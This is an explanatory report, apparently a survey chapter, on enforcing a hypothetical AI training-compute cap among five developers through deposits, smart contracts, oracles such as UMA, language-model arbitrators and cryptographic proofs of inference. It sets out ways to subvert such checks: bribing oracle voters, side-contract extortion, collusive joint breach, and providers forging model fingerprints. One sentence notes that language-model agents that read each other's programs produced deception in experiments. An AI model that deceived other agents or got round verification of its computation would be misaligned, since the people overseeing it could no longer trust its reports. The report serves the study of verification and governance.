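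Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for any agent, even a malicious one, and have put the theory into the proof-checking language Lean. But the guarantee depends on things the parties must trust, including the proof checker, the rest of the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what the tools do. If a booking service charges more than its description allows, a correct proof won't keep the family within budget. Questions that no formula can settle, such as whether a hotel is any good, go to an agreed "expert", whose answer the contract treats as true. The expert could be a particular AI model with a fixed prompt.

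Someone also has to run the Airlock, and Ciliberto and colleagues describe a third party whom both sides trust. They argue that anyone could do this, since the parties can use attestation to check which software is running, but this moves some of the trust to the chip that signs the attestation. They haven't yet evaluated whether agents can find the necessary proofs quickly and cheaply enough for ordinary work.

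An Airlock could enforce the five developers' cap directly if every training job had to pass through it. Developer B would have to give up any other way of starting jobs on its own chips, which is a much greater concession than posting a deposit. The other four would also need to know that B had no chips elsewhere.

### Contracts that carry threats

A contract makes a promise believable because its owner can't back out later. It can make a threat believable for the same reason.

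*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) illustrates this with a game between a leader and a follower. The follower moves first and can yield, which gives the leader 1 point and takes 1 from the follower. If the follower refuses, the leader can either inflict an infinite loss on both players or do nothing.

Without contracts, the follower can safely refuse, because the leader would then only hurt itself by choosing ruin. But suppose the leader first deploys a contract that automatically brings ruin if the follower refuses. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach model this as a cut in the game tree, the diagram of all possible moves, because the contract removes the branch where the leader relents. The follower must now choose between losing 1 point and losing everything, so it yields. The leader never has to carry out the threat and loses nothing by making it.

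Ransomware resembles this game, as Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) note in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*. It encrypts a victim's files and will restore them only in return for a payment. The paper calls a contract a "side contract" if someone deploys it to act for them in a different game, including one set up by another contract.

Developer A could use a side contract to extort money from the other four. A could place $1 billion in a contract that destroys the money if A keeps to the training cap, unless the others first pay A $50 million each. If they refuse, A loses more by keeping to the cap than by breaking it, even counting the deposit it would forfeit under the main agreement. If the cap is worth $400 million to each of the others, they would do better to pay.

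In a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed a market with one dominant firm in 1934, the leader commits to a strategy and the follower chooses the best response to it. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach show that giving one player a contract produces this equilibrium.

If the follower can also deploy a contract, the leader gains more power because it can make its own contract depend on the follower's. The leader commits to a response to each strategy the follower might commit to, which lets it punish the follower for choosing the wrong contract. This is called a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium.

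Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, explain the difference using the sealed letters that British prime ministers write to the commanders of nuclear submarines. The letters say what to do if a nuclear attack destroys the government. An order to retaliate could deter an attack, provided the enemy expects the commanders to obey. But if the enemy's spies can read the letter, the enemy can order its own submarines, before the letter is written, to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. Committing first gives the enemy the advantage, because an order to retaliate would then bring on the attack, while an order not to would leave the country undefended.

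It can be very hard to tell whether a game is open to such threats. The obvious method is to examine every possible cut, but the number of cuts grows exponentially with the size of the game tree. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a fast method for games in which two players have contracts and everyone can see all earlier moves. When some moves are hidden, the problem becomes NP-complete with just one contract and three players, so no one knows a method that is fast in every case, although a proposed solution is easy to check. With an unlimited number of contracts, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe is harder still.

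The five developers' agreement is of the difficult kind because training runs are hidden moves and any developer could deploy a side contract. These results concern the worst case, however, and the developers could still examine a simplified version of their agreement by brute force. That would probably be worth doing before they locked up billions of dollars.

### Contracts against outsiders

Contracts let parties threaten each other, but they can also help them cooperate at someone else's expense, as Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) show in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*.

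Suppose three firms are bidding for two identical items. The firms value an item at $6, $8 and $10, and each knows the others' values. The two highest bidders each win an item and pay what they bid. Normally the $8 and $10 firms bid just over $6, which is enough to beat the third firm. They gain about $2 and $4, the third firm gains nothing, and the seller receives about $12.

The $10 firm now deploys a contract with two branches. If both rivals commit to bidding the smallest possible amount, a tiny fraction of a cent, the contract bids twice that. Otherwise it bids just over $6 as usual. If the rivals agree, the $10 firm gets an item for almost nothing, and the other two have an even chance of getting the second item for almost nothing. Those chances are worth $3 and $4 to them, up from $0 and $2. All three firms gain, and the seller loses nearly all of its revenue.

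The attack depends on the bidders valuing the items fairly similarly. If the middle firm valued an item at more than $12, it would rather pay $6 than take an even chance of getting it free. In larger auctions, the leader can get a few such bidders to cooperate by guaranteeing each of them an item. Landis and Schwartzbach calculate that if values are spread evenly over a range, the attack very probably works as long as bidders outnumber items by less than 53%.

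The motivating example is the auction in which users of Ethereum, a public ledger that runs smart contracts, bid for space in the next block. The same attack could work there, although users would still pay a base fee set by the network. The participants who assemble the blocks and collect the bids would bear the loss. This result is theoretical, and in practice the bidders would have to estimate how much the space is worth to each other. But they could form the cartel without meeting or trusting each other, because each bidder could read the leader's contract.

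The five developers' agreement also creates a risk of collusion, because forfeited deposits go to the other members. If B were found guilty, each of the other four would receive about $208 million of its $833 million deposit. That would give them a motive to bribe whoever decides the case, and B a motive to outbid them.

Joint breach is a further problem. If all five developers broke the cap, each would forfeit $833 million and receive four payments of $208 million, so the penalties would cancel out. The five might want this if, for example, a sixth developer outside the agreement pulled ahead, and they could arrange it with contracts that commit each of them to break the cap if the other four do. A government or public relying on the cap would have no protection. Destroying the forfeited money, or giving it to someone outside the group, would remove both problems, but innocent members would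 then get no compensation when another broke its promise.

Contracts can also pay strangers to do harm. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes "rogue" smart contracts that offer a reward for a crime, such as vandalising the Washington Monument. Before acting, the criminal chooses a "calling card" and sends the contract a commitment to it, much as developer B commits to its training log. This helps link the crime to the person claiming the reward. The contract must still verify that the crime took place, and the evidence may not come in a standard form that ordinary code can process. AI could make that judgement, according to the survey, which would remove one practical obstacle to such contracts.

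### Which agreements withstand side contracts

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if side contracts leave its equilibrium payoffs unchanged, whatever order the players deploy them in. The simplest case is a game whose equilibrium is already every player's favourite outcome, so no one can gain from a threat. The prisoner's dilemma does not fit this case, because each player would most like to break the cap while the other keeps it.

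Small details can determine whether a contract is resilient. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two published designs for selling an item through a smart contract that holds the payment.

In one design for selling a digital file, the seller publishes the file's hash beforehand, and the buyer and seller each add a deposit to the contract. If the buyer complains about the file, the contract checks it against the hash. If they match, the contract pays the seller as usual and the buyer loses its deposit. If the file is worth $100 to the buyer, the price is $60 and the deposit is $30, the buyer gains $40 in a normal sale. But the seller can deploy a side contract that sends the wrong file unless the buyer commits to complaining about the right one. If the buyer agrees, it gets the file but loses its deposit, for a gain of $10. If it refuses, it gets its money back and gains nothing, so it agrees.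 This leaves the buyer $30 worse off than in an honest sale, but the seller earns the same, so only a spiteful seller would do it.

The other design works for items that a program can't check. If the buyer complains, the seller can concede or contest it. If the seller contests it, a judge who sometimes makes mistakes decides who was honest, and both will already have put down deposits. This design is resilient because a seller who forced the buyer to make a false complaint would risk the judge wrongly believing it, and so has no reason to try. The buyer also has less to fear from the threat.

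The judge's mistakes still weaken the contract as the deposit formula predicts. If the judge is wrong with probability γ in either direction, then *p* = 1 − γ and *f* = γ, so *p* − *f* = 1 − 2γ. The published security guarantee for this design contains the same factor. With suitable deposits and a price of *x*, anyone who departs from honest behaviour loses at least *x*(1 − 2γ) on average. For a $60 item and a judge who errs 10% of the time, that average loss is at least $48.

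Landis and Schwartzbach also prove that a game that is resilient when a given number of players can deploy contracts remains resilient when fewer can. The five developers should therefore test their agreement assuming that all five will use side contracts. Testing them one at a time isn't enough, because the paper includes a game that withstands any single side contract but fails when two players have them.

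Victims of a threat can sometimes counter it with a threat of their own, but this too depends on the order in which players commit. In a three-player example from the same paper, one player uses a contract to force a second player into a choice that hurts a third. The third player can prevent this by committing first to a response that makes the threat harmless. If it commits last, the others know that it will do whatever suits it best at that point, so the original threat works.

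The developers could forbid side contracts in the agreement, but they would then have to detect them, and a member could deploy one through an account that nobody connects with that member.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews several ways to make commitments safer for AI agents that can read or simulate each other's programs. In one approach, agents disclose private information on condition that others do the same, which can make efficient agreements possible. Another is the "safe Pareto improvement", a restriction on what the parties may commit to that is guaranteed to leave none of them worse off. But being able to simulate another agent can also make new threats possible, and experiments in which language models read each other's programs have produced deception as well as cooperation.

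None of these methods necessarily protects people outside the agreement. To protect them, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that certain contracts might need additional approval or public disclosure before anyone can use an Airlock to enforce them. Someone would then need the authority to reject a contract.

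## How a contract learns what happened outside the ledger

A contract can take developer B's $833 million deposit only after an oracle reports whether B trained a model above the cap, and the ledger cannot check that report. This is known as the oracle problem. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, cites an estimate that financial applications on ledgers lost over $400 million in 2022 to 41 attacks that manipulated their oracles.

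### Four kinds of oracle

The simplest oracle is one named reporter. Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market where customers bet on future events, has its own staff check each outcome against a source named in advance, such as official statistics. An internal committee handles ambiguous cases. The five developers could likewise appoint an auditor. An auditor can answer almost any question, but all five would have to trust it, and B would have only one party to bribe or mislead.

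Using a committee of reporters reduces reliance on any one of them. Chainlink, which supplies data such as prices to smart contracts, combines answers from several operators. Suppose five inspectors each report B's largest run and the contract uses the median. Two dishonest inspectors can't push the result outside the range of the three honest reports, but three dishonest ones can. The median also offers no protection if all five inspectors copy their figures from B's log.

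A sensor, such as a power meter at B's data centre, takes human judgement out of the reporting. But B might tamper with it, and even an accurate meter can't show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. People can also manipulate what a sensor measures. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions research on traders who moved a market price shortly before an automated feed settled bets on it.

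The last kind is a vote among holders of a certain token, with rewards for those who agree with the majority. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate when they can't communicate. Each voter wants to match the others, and the truth is the natural choice (a "Schelling point") because it is the one answer they can all find independently. But the reward is for matching, so a voter who expects most of the others to give a false answer earns more by giving it too.

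### UMA's optimistic oracle

UMA is a voting oracle that settles bets on Polymarket, a large prediction market built on a public ledger. Polymarket's customers buy Yes or No shares in a question, and each share pays $1 if its answer is right. UMA is called "optimistic" because it accepts an answer unless someone objects.

1. Claim. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, typically $750.
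2. Challenge window. Others have a set period to object, which Kota gives as between two hours and two days. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. Dispute. A challenger deposits the same amount as the proposer. On Polymarket, the first dispute usually resets the question, so that someone can propose an answer again. If the new answer also meets a challenge, the question goes to a vote.
4. Token vote. Only people who have staked their UMA tokens, which means locking them up, can vote. They have 24 hours to submit a hash of their vote and another 24 to reveal it, UMA explains. Those who voted with the majority earn rewards and the others lose some of their stake.

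The rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0* require at least 5 million tokens to take part and 65% of all staked tokens to back the same answer. Otherwise the vote rolls over to another round.

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the history of 185,550 Polymarket questions from ledger records up to 30 November 2025. The history includes 159,447 proposed answers and 1,604 disputes, or about one dispute per hundred proposals. Of these disputes, 253 came after a reset, and the median time from such a dispute to a settled answer was 2.8 to 3.7 days, depending on the software version. The questions' creators also published 1,549 clarifications of the rules, most of them after the question had gone to the oracle but before anyone had proposed an answer.

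### Why few disputes do not show accuracy

UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) advertises a 98.6% rate of "dispute-free resolutions" as a sign of reliability. Many of the undisputed answers are surely right, since many questions are about facts anyone can look up, such as sports results. But an answer can go undisputed because nobody checked it or because objecting wasn't worth the risk.

Suppose a challenger who wins receives half of the proposer's $750, and one who loses forfeits $750. If *w* is the chance of winning, a challenge pays on average only if

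375*w* > 750(1 − *w*), and therefore *w* > 2/3.

Someone who knows that an answer is false, but sees only a 60% chance that the voters will agree, will stay silent unless they have enough money at stake in the question itself.

In November 2025, 99.9% of first proposals on the newest version of the oracle that Nechepurenko studied matched the final answer. Nearly all of that agreement is automatic, because an undisputed proposal becomes the final answer, and Nechepurenko warns against treating the figure as a measure of accuracy. A test of accuracy would check a random sample of undisputed answers against outside evidence.

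Disputes aren't a good measure of error either. Liu and colleagues found that 54% of 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 ended in "too early", which means someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one. The same answer might have been right a week later.

A lack of objections would be even weaker evidence in the five-developer agreement. Polymarket's traders can usually look up what happened. If B claims that none of its runs passed the cap, the other four developers have a strong motive to object but may have no evidence to support an objection, and the claim becomes final when the window closes.

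### The minerals deal

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Trading came to about $7 million. The two governments were reportedly working on a deal but had signed nothing when someone proposed the answer Yes. Someone else disputed it, so the question went to UMA's voters. They chose Yes, and holders of No shares lost their money.

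Suspicion fell on an account called BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million UMA tokens, making it one of the five largest stakers, according to *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*. The account can't have decided the vote alone, because UMA's thresholds required at least 65% of 5 million tokens, or 3.25 million, for Yes, and it supplied at most about 40% of those. Its owner may have had other accounts, or other voters may have agreed for their own reasons.

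The same report found that nobody seemed to have made much money from the result, which makes fraud for profit a less convincing explanation. Some voters may have misread the question. Others may have guessed how the large holders would vote and joined them to avoid a penalty. UMA hides votes to prevent this, but its *DVM 2.0 FAQ* says that people discuss disputes at length in its public chat channels, where voters can get a good idea of what others think.

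Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution* reports that Polymarket acknowledged the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds. Later that year, Polymarket began using a version of the oracle that can limit proposals to a list of approved addresses. Nechepurenko found that by November 2025, one address was making 45% of the proposals on that version, and the top five were making 71%. Approved proposers may be less likely to answer too early, as the first proposer did in the minerals market. But the list doesn't change the vote, which is where that market went wrong.

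Voting power has stayed concentrated. The survey *SoK* (2025) reports that the top five UMA accounts held 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 held over 65%, enough to pass any result. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, June 2026) reports that nine holders had half of the voting power. A lawsuit alleges that Polymarket's way of settling bets is open to manipulation, according to *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026).

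### The price of a false verdict

UMA acknowledges in its documentation that anyone who pays enough can corrupt an oracle on a ledger. It therefore considers an oracle secure only if corrupting it costs more than the attacker would gain. That cost is supposed to come from the token's price. UMA argues that if 65% of the stake voted for a false answer, the token would lose much of its value and the attackers would lose money.

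The attackers can't lose more than their tokens are worth. Let *S* be the value of all staked tokens, *a* the share needed to pass a result, and *P* the profit from a false one. Security then requires at least

*aS* ≥ *P*, and therefore *S* ≥ *P*/*a*.

For an $833 million deposit and a 65% threshold, *S* must be at least $833 million/0.65, or about $1.28 billion. On 4 December 2026, CoinMarketCap's *UMA price* listed the token at $0.2051 and the total value of tokens in circulation at $18.91 million. Even if holders staked all of them, the stake would be only about 1/68 of the required minimum.

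If B were guilty, it could save its deposit by paying voters to find it innocent. Tokens making up 65% of the circulating supply are worth about $12.3 million. B could offer their owners twice that amount and still be over $800 million better off. It wouldn't need to buy any tokens, so it wouldn't drive up the price.

Blocking a verdict would cost even less. With just over 35% of the stake on its side, B could prevent any answer from reaching 65%, and the vote would keep rolling over to another round until UMA deleted it after a certain number of rounds. The developers' contract would have to specify what happens to the deposit then. If B gets it back, blocking the vote has the same result for B as winning it.

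The token's price also changes while the deposit stays the same. At the token's peak price of $43.37 in February 2021, today's supply would have been worth $4 billion, enough to meet the condition if holders staked about a third of it. The price has since fallen by more than 99%. An agreement could therefore be secure when the developers sign it and insecure a few months later, even if nobody changes the contract. *SoK* points out that a successful attack could lower the price and make the next attack cheaper.

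Among 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets, Liu and colleagues found 24 in which the money at stake was more than the voters of UMA, Polymarket's oracle, could secure. They propose accepting a question for a vote only when there is enough stake behind it. A trusted reviewer could then examine contested results and take the stake of anyone who voted for a false answer. In their simulations, rewards of at most about $480 per question attracted enough voters for 99% of the accepted markets, even when checking costs were high.

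This looks like a good design for thousands of small questions. The five developers, however, expect at most a few verdicts a year, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Questions that large would bypass the voters and go straight to the reviewer, so the developers may as well appoint a panel of reviewers from the beginning. B could try to bribe a panel too, but its members would be named people with careers to lose and legal duties to meet. *SoK* also favours convening a larger panel for each appeal, at a higher fee, so that influencing the outcome gets more expensive as a dispute goes on.

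### Disagreement about words

Honest voters can disagree as well. One Polymarket question asked whether Ukraine's President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025, and drew more than $200 million in trading. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it had no tie or that the pieces didn't match. UMA's voters decided on No, and many traders were furious. UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation, according to Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*

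The outcomes of some other large markets have depended on a single word. The $345 million market that Dina describes required a "permanent" end to hostilities between the United States and Iran, but the two countries had announced an interim agreement. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a dispute over whether Polymarket's US platform was "live" when only a small group of testers could use it. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) notes that the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess had two declared winners, but the market's rules allowed only one answer to be true.

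"Training run" is at least as ambiguous as "suit". The five developers' cap is exactly 10²⁷ operations, but the promise doesn't specify which operations count toward it.

| What B does | What the promise leaves open | A rule that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model with 6 × 10²⁶ operations, then improves it with 6 × 10²⁶ more | Whether this is one run or two | Add up everything that went into the final model |
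| Has an older model write training data, using 5 × 10²⁶ operations, then trains a new model on it with 7 × 10²⁶ | Whether writing the data counts as training | Include the operations used to produce data |
| Abandons a model after 7 × 10²⁶ operations and starts again from scratch with 7 × 10²⁶ more | Whether failed attempts count | Exclude an attempt if nothing from it is reused |
| Starts a run in November 2026 and passes the cap in January 2027 | Whether the promise covers runs that began before it | Go by the date on which the total passes the cap |

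A larger stake would not help in these cases. If honest voters split 60 to 40 on whether B's two stages are one run, neither side reaches 65%. Because the rewards go to the majority, voters also have a reason to pick the reading they think is popular, even if they find another more sensible. Liu and colleagues leave such questions out of their security proof because a rule that punishes incorrect votes makes no sense when there is no single correct answer.

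Vague terms also make deposits less effective, since a developer acting in good faith may lose its money. In the earlier deposit formula, with a $400 million gain and a 50% chance of detection, the necessary deposit rises from $833 million to $1 billion if the chance of a false alarm increases from 2% to 10%.

Liu and colleagues suggest ordinary drafting remedies: clearer wording, named sources, cutoff times, rules for edge cases and clarifications issued promptly. The timing of clarifications matters a lot because, before anyone has started a doubtful run, the five developers can discuss the general rule without knowing whom it will favour. Once B has spent $200 million on such a run, they can all see who would benefit from each possible clarification. The agreement could therefore let a developer describe a planned run to the panel and get a binding answer before starting it.

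### Language models as arbitrators

AI models could read the evidence and the rules at far lower cost than a human panel. Ciliberto and colleagues' contracts already allow the agreed expert to be a model.

Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions. The models could search the web but were told to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered every question three times, and its most common answer counted as its final answer.

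| Model | Agreement with UMA's result |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% |

These figures measure agreement with UMA, not accuracy. In a case like the minerals market, a model that spotted the voters' mistake would have been marked wrong. Some models may also have seen reports of the result, because the only safeguard was an instruction not to use later information.

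The models were much worse at predicting which questions would lead to disputes. Given only the rules and dates, the best of the four tested was right 57% of the time on a set where guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mostly from unexpected events and conflicting reports. If so, asking a model to look for loopholes in the developers' agreement would be of limited help, though newer models may do better.

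Kota used a better standard of truth, the answers Kalshi's staff had settled on for 1,189 questions. Three models (GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) received the same set of up to ten web sources for each question. DeepSeek had the highest score of any single model, 82.4%. A vote weighted by each model's confidence scored 83.4%. Answering No every time would have scored 59%.

The vote added so little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. If three models were each right 82% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, below that of any model working alone. Kota attributes this to models switching from right answers to wrong ones that other models stated confidently.

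Accuracy also varied by subject, from above 92% for sports and finance to below 67% for cryptocurrency and questions about companies, the category closest to a dispute about a training run. Kota says AI oracles are particularly weak on dates, because models confuse events before a deadline with events after it. That could matter for a training run already under way when the agreement starts.

These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would probably score higher. Kota's most useful finding may be that the three models were right 97.9% of the time on the 47% of questions where they all agreed with high confidence. An oracle could settle such questions automatically and send the rest to people. That would suit a busy prediction market, but an error rate of about 2% is still high when each error could cost someone $833 million, and the developers would have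 few enough cases for people to review them all.

An AI arbitrator would also face problems that these tests don't cover. Many of the best models come from companies that might be parties to such an agreement, and A probably wouldn't accept a verdict from B's model. The five could choose a model with public weights and fix its version and prompt in advance. But then B could run its own copy and rewrite its evidence until the copy ruled for B. Keeping the model secret would prevent this, but the five would then have to trust whoever runs it.

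Better models would not supply missing evidence. In both studies, the arbitrators could read public reports about what had happened. But the main records of a training run are B's own, and an arbitrator who sees only those must take B's word unless B can prove something about the computation itself.

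## Proving which AI computation was run

Developer B could support its claim about which computation it ran in four ways. It could have someone else repeat the work, send compact fingerprints of its intermediate results, attach a cryptographic proof, or provide a statement signed by its chips about the software they ran. The methods differ mainly in how much B has to reveal and whom the other four developers have to trust.

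### Repeating the work with a referee

If developer C repeats B's training run and gets a different model, one of them has made a mistake or lied, but comparing the models doesn't show which. A referee could find out by doing the whole run a third time, but that would take an enormous amount of computation. With Verde, a system from the start-up Gensyn, the referee has to repeat only a single operation.

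Suppose B and C each train a model for 1,048,576 steps with the same code, data and starting weights (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each keeps a hash of the weights after every step. If their final hashes differ, the referee proceeds as follows.

1. The referee asks both for their hash after step 524,288. If the two match, the trouble lies in the second half of the run, and otherwise in the first half.
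2. The referee keeps halving the range. After 20 questions, one step remains, before which B and C agree and after which they don't.
3. That step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications. The referee searches through these in the same way for the operation where the two part company.
4. The referee recomputes that operation from inputs that B and C both accept, and rules against whoever gave the wrong output.

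An honest participant wins every such dispute, so one is enough, however many others lie. But if everyone who repeats the run colludes, they all report the same result and the referee has no dispute to settle. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that an outsider can't check the result alone.

Somebody also has to repeat the entire run. For a run near the cap, C would need about 100,000 chips for nearly four months. It would also need B's code and data, and would end up with a copy of B's model. B would be very unlikely to agree to that, so the method is better suited to projects that plan to publish their models than to rivals.

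### Fingerprints that tolerate rounding

Hashes match only if the results are identical to the last digit, which AI chips don't normally produce. The chips store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 comes to 1.00, because each sum is rounded back down to 1.00, whereas 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) comes to 1.01. Different chips add in different orders, and even one chip may change its order when it has more requests to handle.

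Small differences can change what a language model writes. Models process text in short pieces called tokens, which are unrelated to the tokens on a ledger. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran one prompt through the model Qwen-3-235B 1,000 times. The test produced 80 different responses, even though the software always chose the token to which the model gave the highest probability.

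Verde deals with this by using its own software library to fix the order of arithmetic. Statistical fingerprints instead allow for small differences. In *TOPLOC*, a 2025 method, the provider runs the model and records the 128 largest values in its final layer and their positions. A checker runs the same model on the same text and tests whether its own largest values are close enough. In the TOPLOC paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues, however, report that its single threshold misses minor changes such as quantisation, which means storing numbers with fewer digits to save money.

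This kind of fingerprint also doesn't prove that the advertised model wrote the text, because the provider could write anything and then run it through that model to get a perfect fingerprint.

DiFR closes that gap by checking how the provider chose each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software typically adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the seed can reproduce them.

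1. The provider and the checker agree on a seed, and the provider generates its response as usual.
2. The checker feeds the prompt and the response through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating the text.
3. At each position, the checker adds the same random numbers and notes which token it would have picked.
4. If the provider picked another token, the checker records how far behind that token was. A near tie suggests rounding, while a large gap suggests a different model or different settings.
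5. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from machines it knows to be honest.

Honest providers and checkers agreed on more than 98% of tokens. When the researchers cut a model's precision to 4 bits, the method could use 300 tokens to rate the altered model as more suspicious than an honest one over 99.9% of the time. But the method was less sensitive when the honest machines included two types of chip. For one model, the extra variation made it hard to spot a slight change in how much randomness the provider used.

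DiFR requires nothing extra from the provider, but the checker needs the model's weights, the full prompt and the seed. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a closed model never have all three. B's rivals wouldn't either, but an inspector might if B trusted the inspector with its weights, which are its most valuable asset.

### How a cryptographic proof works

A cryptographic proof lets someone check a computation without having the model or a large computer. The prover writes the computation as a huge set of equations, then shows that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them.

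The prover first commits to the model's weights and the intermediate results, often with hash trees like the one for B's training log. It can't change these numbers afterwards, but it can open selected parts of them.

Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a row multiplied by a column. Take the row (1, 2, 3, 4) and the column (2, 1, 3, 5):

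1×2 + 2×1 + 3×3 + 4×5 = 33.

Anyone could check this sum directly, but a real row has thousands of entries. A protocol called sumcheck shortens the task by repeatedly folding the row and the column in half. The halves of the row are (1, 2) and (3, 4). For any number *t*, the prover can mix them by taking 1 − *t* times the first half plus *t* times the second, which gives (1 + 2*t*, 2 + 2*t*). Mixing the halves of the column gives (2 + *t*, 1 + 4*t*). The product of the two mixtures is

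*g*(*t*) = (1 + 2*t*)(2 + *t*) + (2 + 2*t*)(1 + 4*t*) = 4 + 15*t* + 10*t*².

Setting *t* = 0 gives the first halves' contribution to the original sum, and setting *t* = 1 gives the second halves' contribution. The protocol runs as follows.

1. The prover sends *g*. The checker confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 4 + 29 = 33.
2. The checker picks a random *t*, say 3. The prover must now show that the folded row (7, 8) times the folded column (5, 13) is *g*(3) = 139.
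3. They fold again. The prover sends *h*(*s*) = (7 + *s*)(5 + 8*s*) = 35 + 61*s* + 8*s*², and the checker confirms that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 35 + 104 = 139.
4. The checker picks a random *s*, say 2. The row has shrunk to 9 and the column to 21, and their product should be *h*(2) = 189.
5. The prover uses its commitments to show that the original row and column do fold down to 9 and 21. Since 9 × 21 = 189, the checker accepts.

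If the prover had claimed a total of 34, it would have had to send a different quadratic in place of *g*. Two different quadratics have the same value at no more than two points, and the random *t* would almost certainly miss those points, leaving the prover with a false claim about the folded row and column. The prover would face the same problem in the next round, and the checker would catch the error in the final multiplication. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system in which the checker's random numbers come from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. With that many, a false claim's chance of going undetected in this two-round example would be at most 4 in 2¹²⁴.

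Each round halves the work, so a row of 8,192 entries needs 13 rounds. To check a matrix product, the checker picks random multipliers that combine the rows of the first matrix into one row and the columns of the second into one column, so that a single sumcheck covers every entry of the product.

Proof systems keep their numbers small by using remainders after division by a prime, *p*. This creates a loophole, since 33 and 33 + *p* leave the same remainder. Sable's prime is about 2³¹, and the system has to prove that its sums stay small enough that a number is never confused with that number plus *p*. In the model's linear layers, the sums stay below 2²⁹.

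Some operations, such as exponentials, are awkward to build from additions and multiplications. For these, both sides use a table of every permitted input with its output, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. Suppose the numbers 10, 20 and 30 stand for three pairs in the table, and the computation used the first twice and the last once. Then for any number *Z*,

1/(*Z* − 10) + 1/(*Z* − 10) + 1/(*Z* − 30) = 2/(*Z* − 10) + 0/(*Z* − 20) + 1/(*Z* − 30).

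The left side has one fraction for each lookup, and the right side has one for each table entry, with the number of times that entry was used as the numerator. If the prover had used a pair numbered 25, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(*Z* − 25), and no choice of counts could make the right side match. The checker tests the equation at one random *Z*. Sable's table has about 67 million rows, and proving a text of 16,384 tokens takes around 700 billion lookups.

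The prover can also derive the random choices by hashing everything it has sent so far. Nobody then has to ask questions live, so B could publish one proof and the other four developers could each check it whenever they liked. They would have to trust the cryptography and the checking software, and they would need the right commitment, because a proof about the wrong model can still be valid.

### FlashProve and Sable

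Proofs of this kind have become much faster. In 2024 the system zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters (weights) over 2,048 tokens. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate that proving a 2,000-token response would take 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate 803-second proof for each token, but newer systems prove all the tokens together. They can do this because, although a model generates its response one token at a time, a prover that already has the response can process it in a single pass.

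Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on 2 November. The system lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that the model produced a given response. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. The proving work depends on the smaller number (Razzaq, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, 2026).

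An earlier open-source system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, and checking the proof took another 17.7 hours, according to 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026). The article cautions that the VerInf and FlashProve tests used different hardware and proved somewhat different tasks. VerInf ran on a small desktop machine, while FlashProve used an H100, a powerful data-centre chip.

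Sable, released at about the same time, proves the computation of a 32-billion-parameter model. Solberg calculates that it is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM, though it ran on a newer chip.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion parameters) |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
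| What a proof covers | By default, one token that follows a given text; optionally, every token of a response, by a looser test | Every token of a response, the random choices behind it and the point where it stops |
| Speed on one chip | 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 requests, or 17 for a single request | 44 tokens a second (4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds) |
| Cost compared with running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
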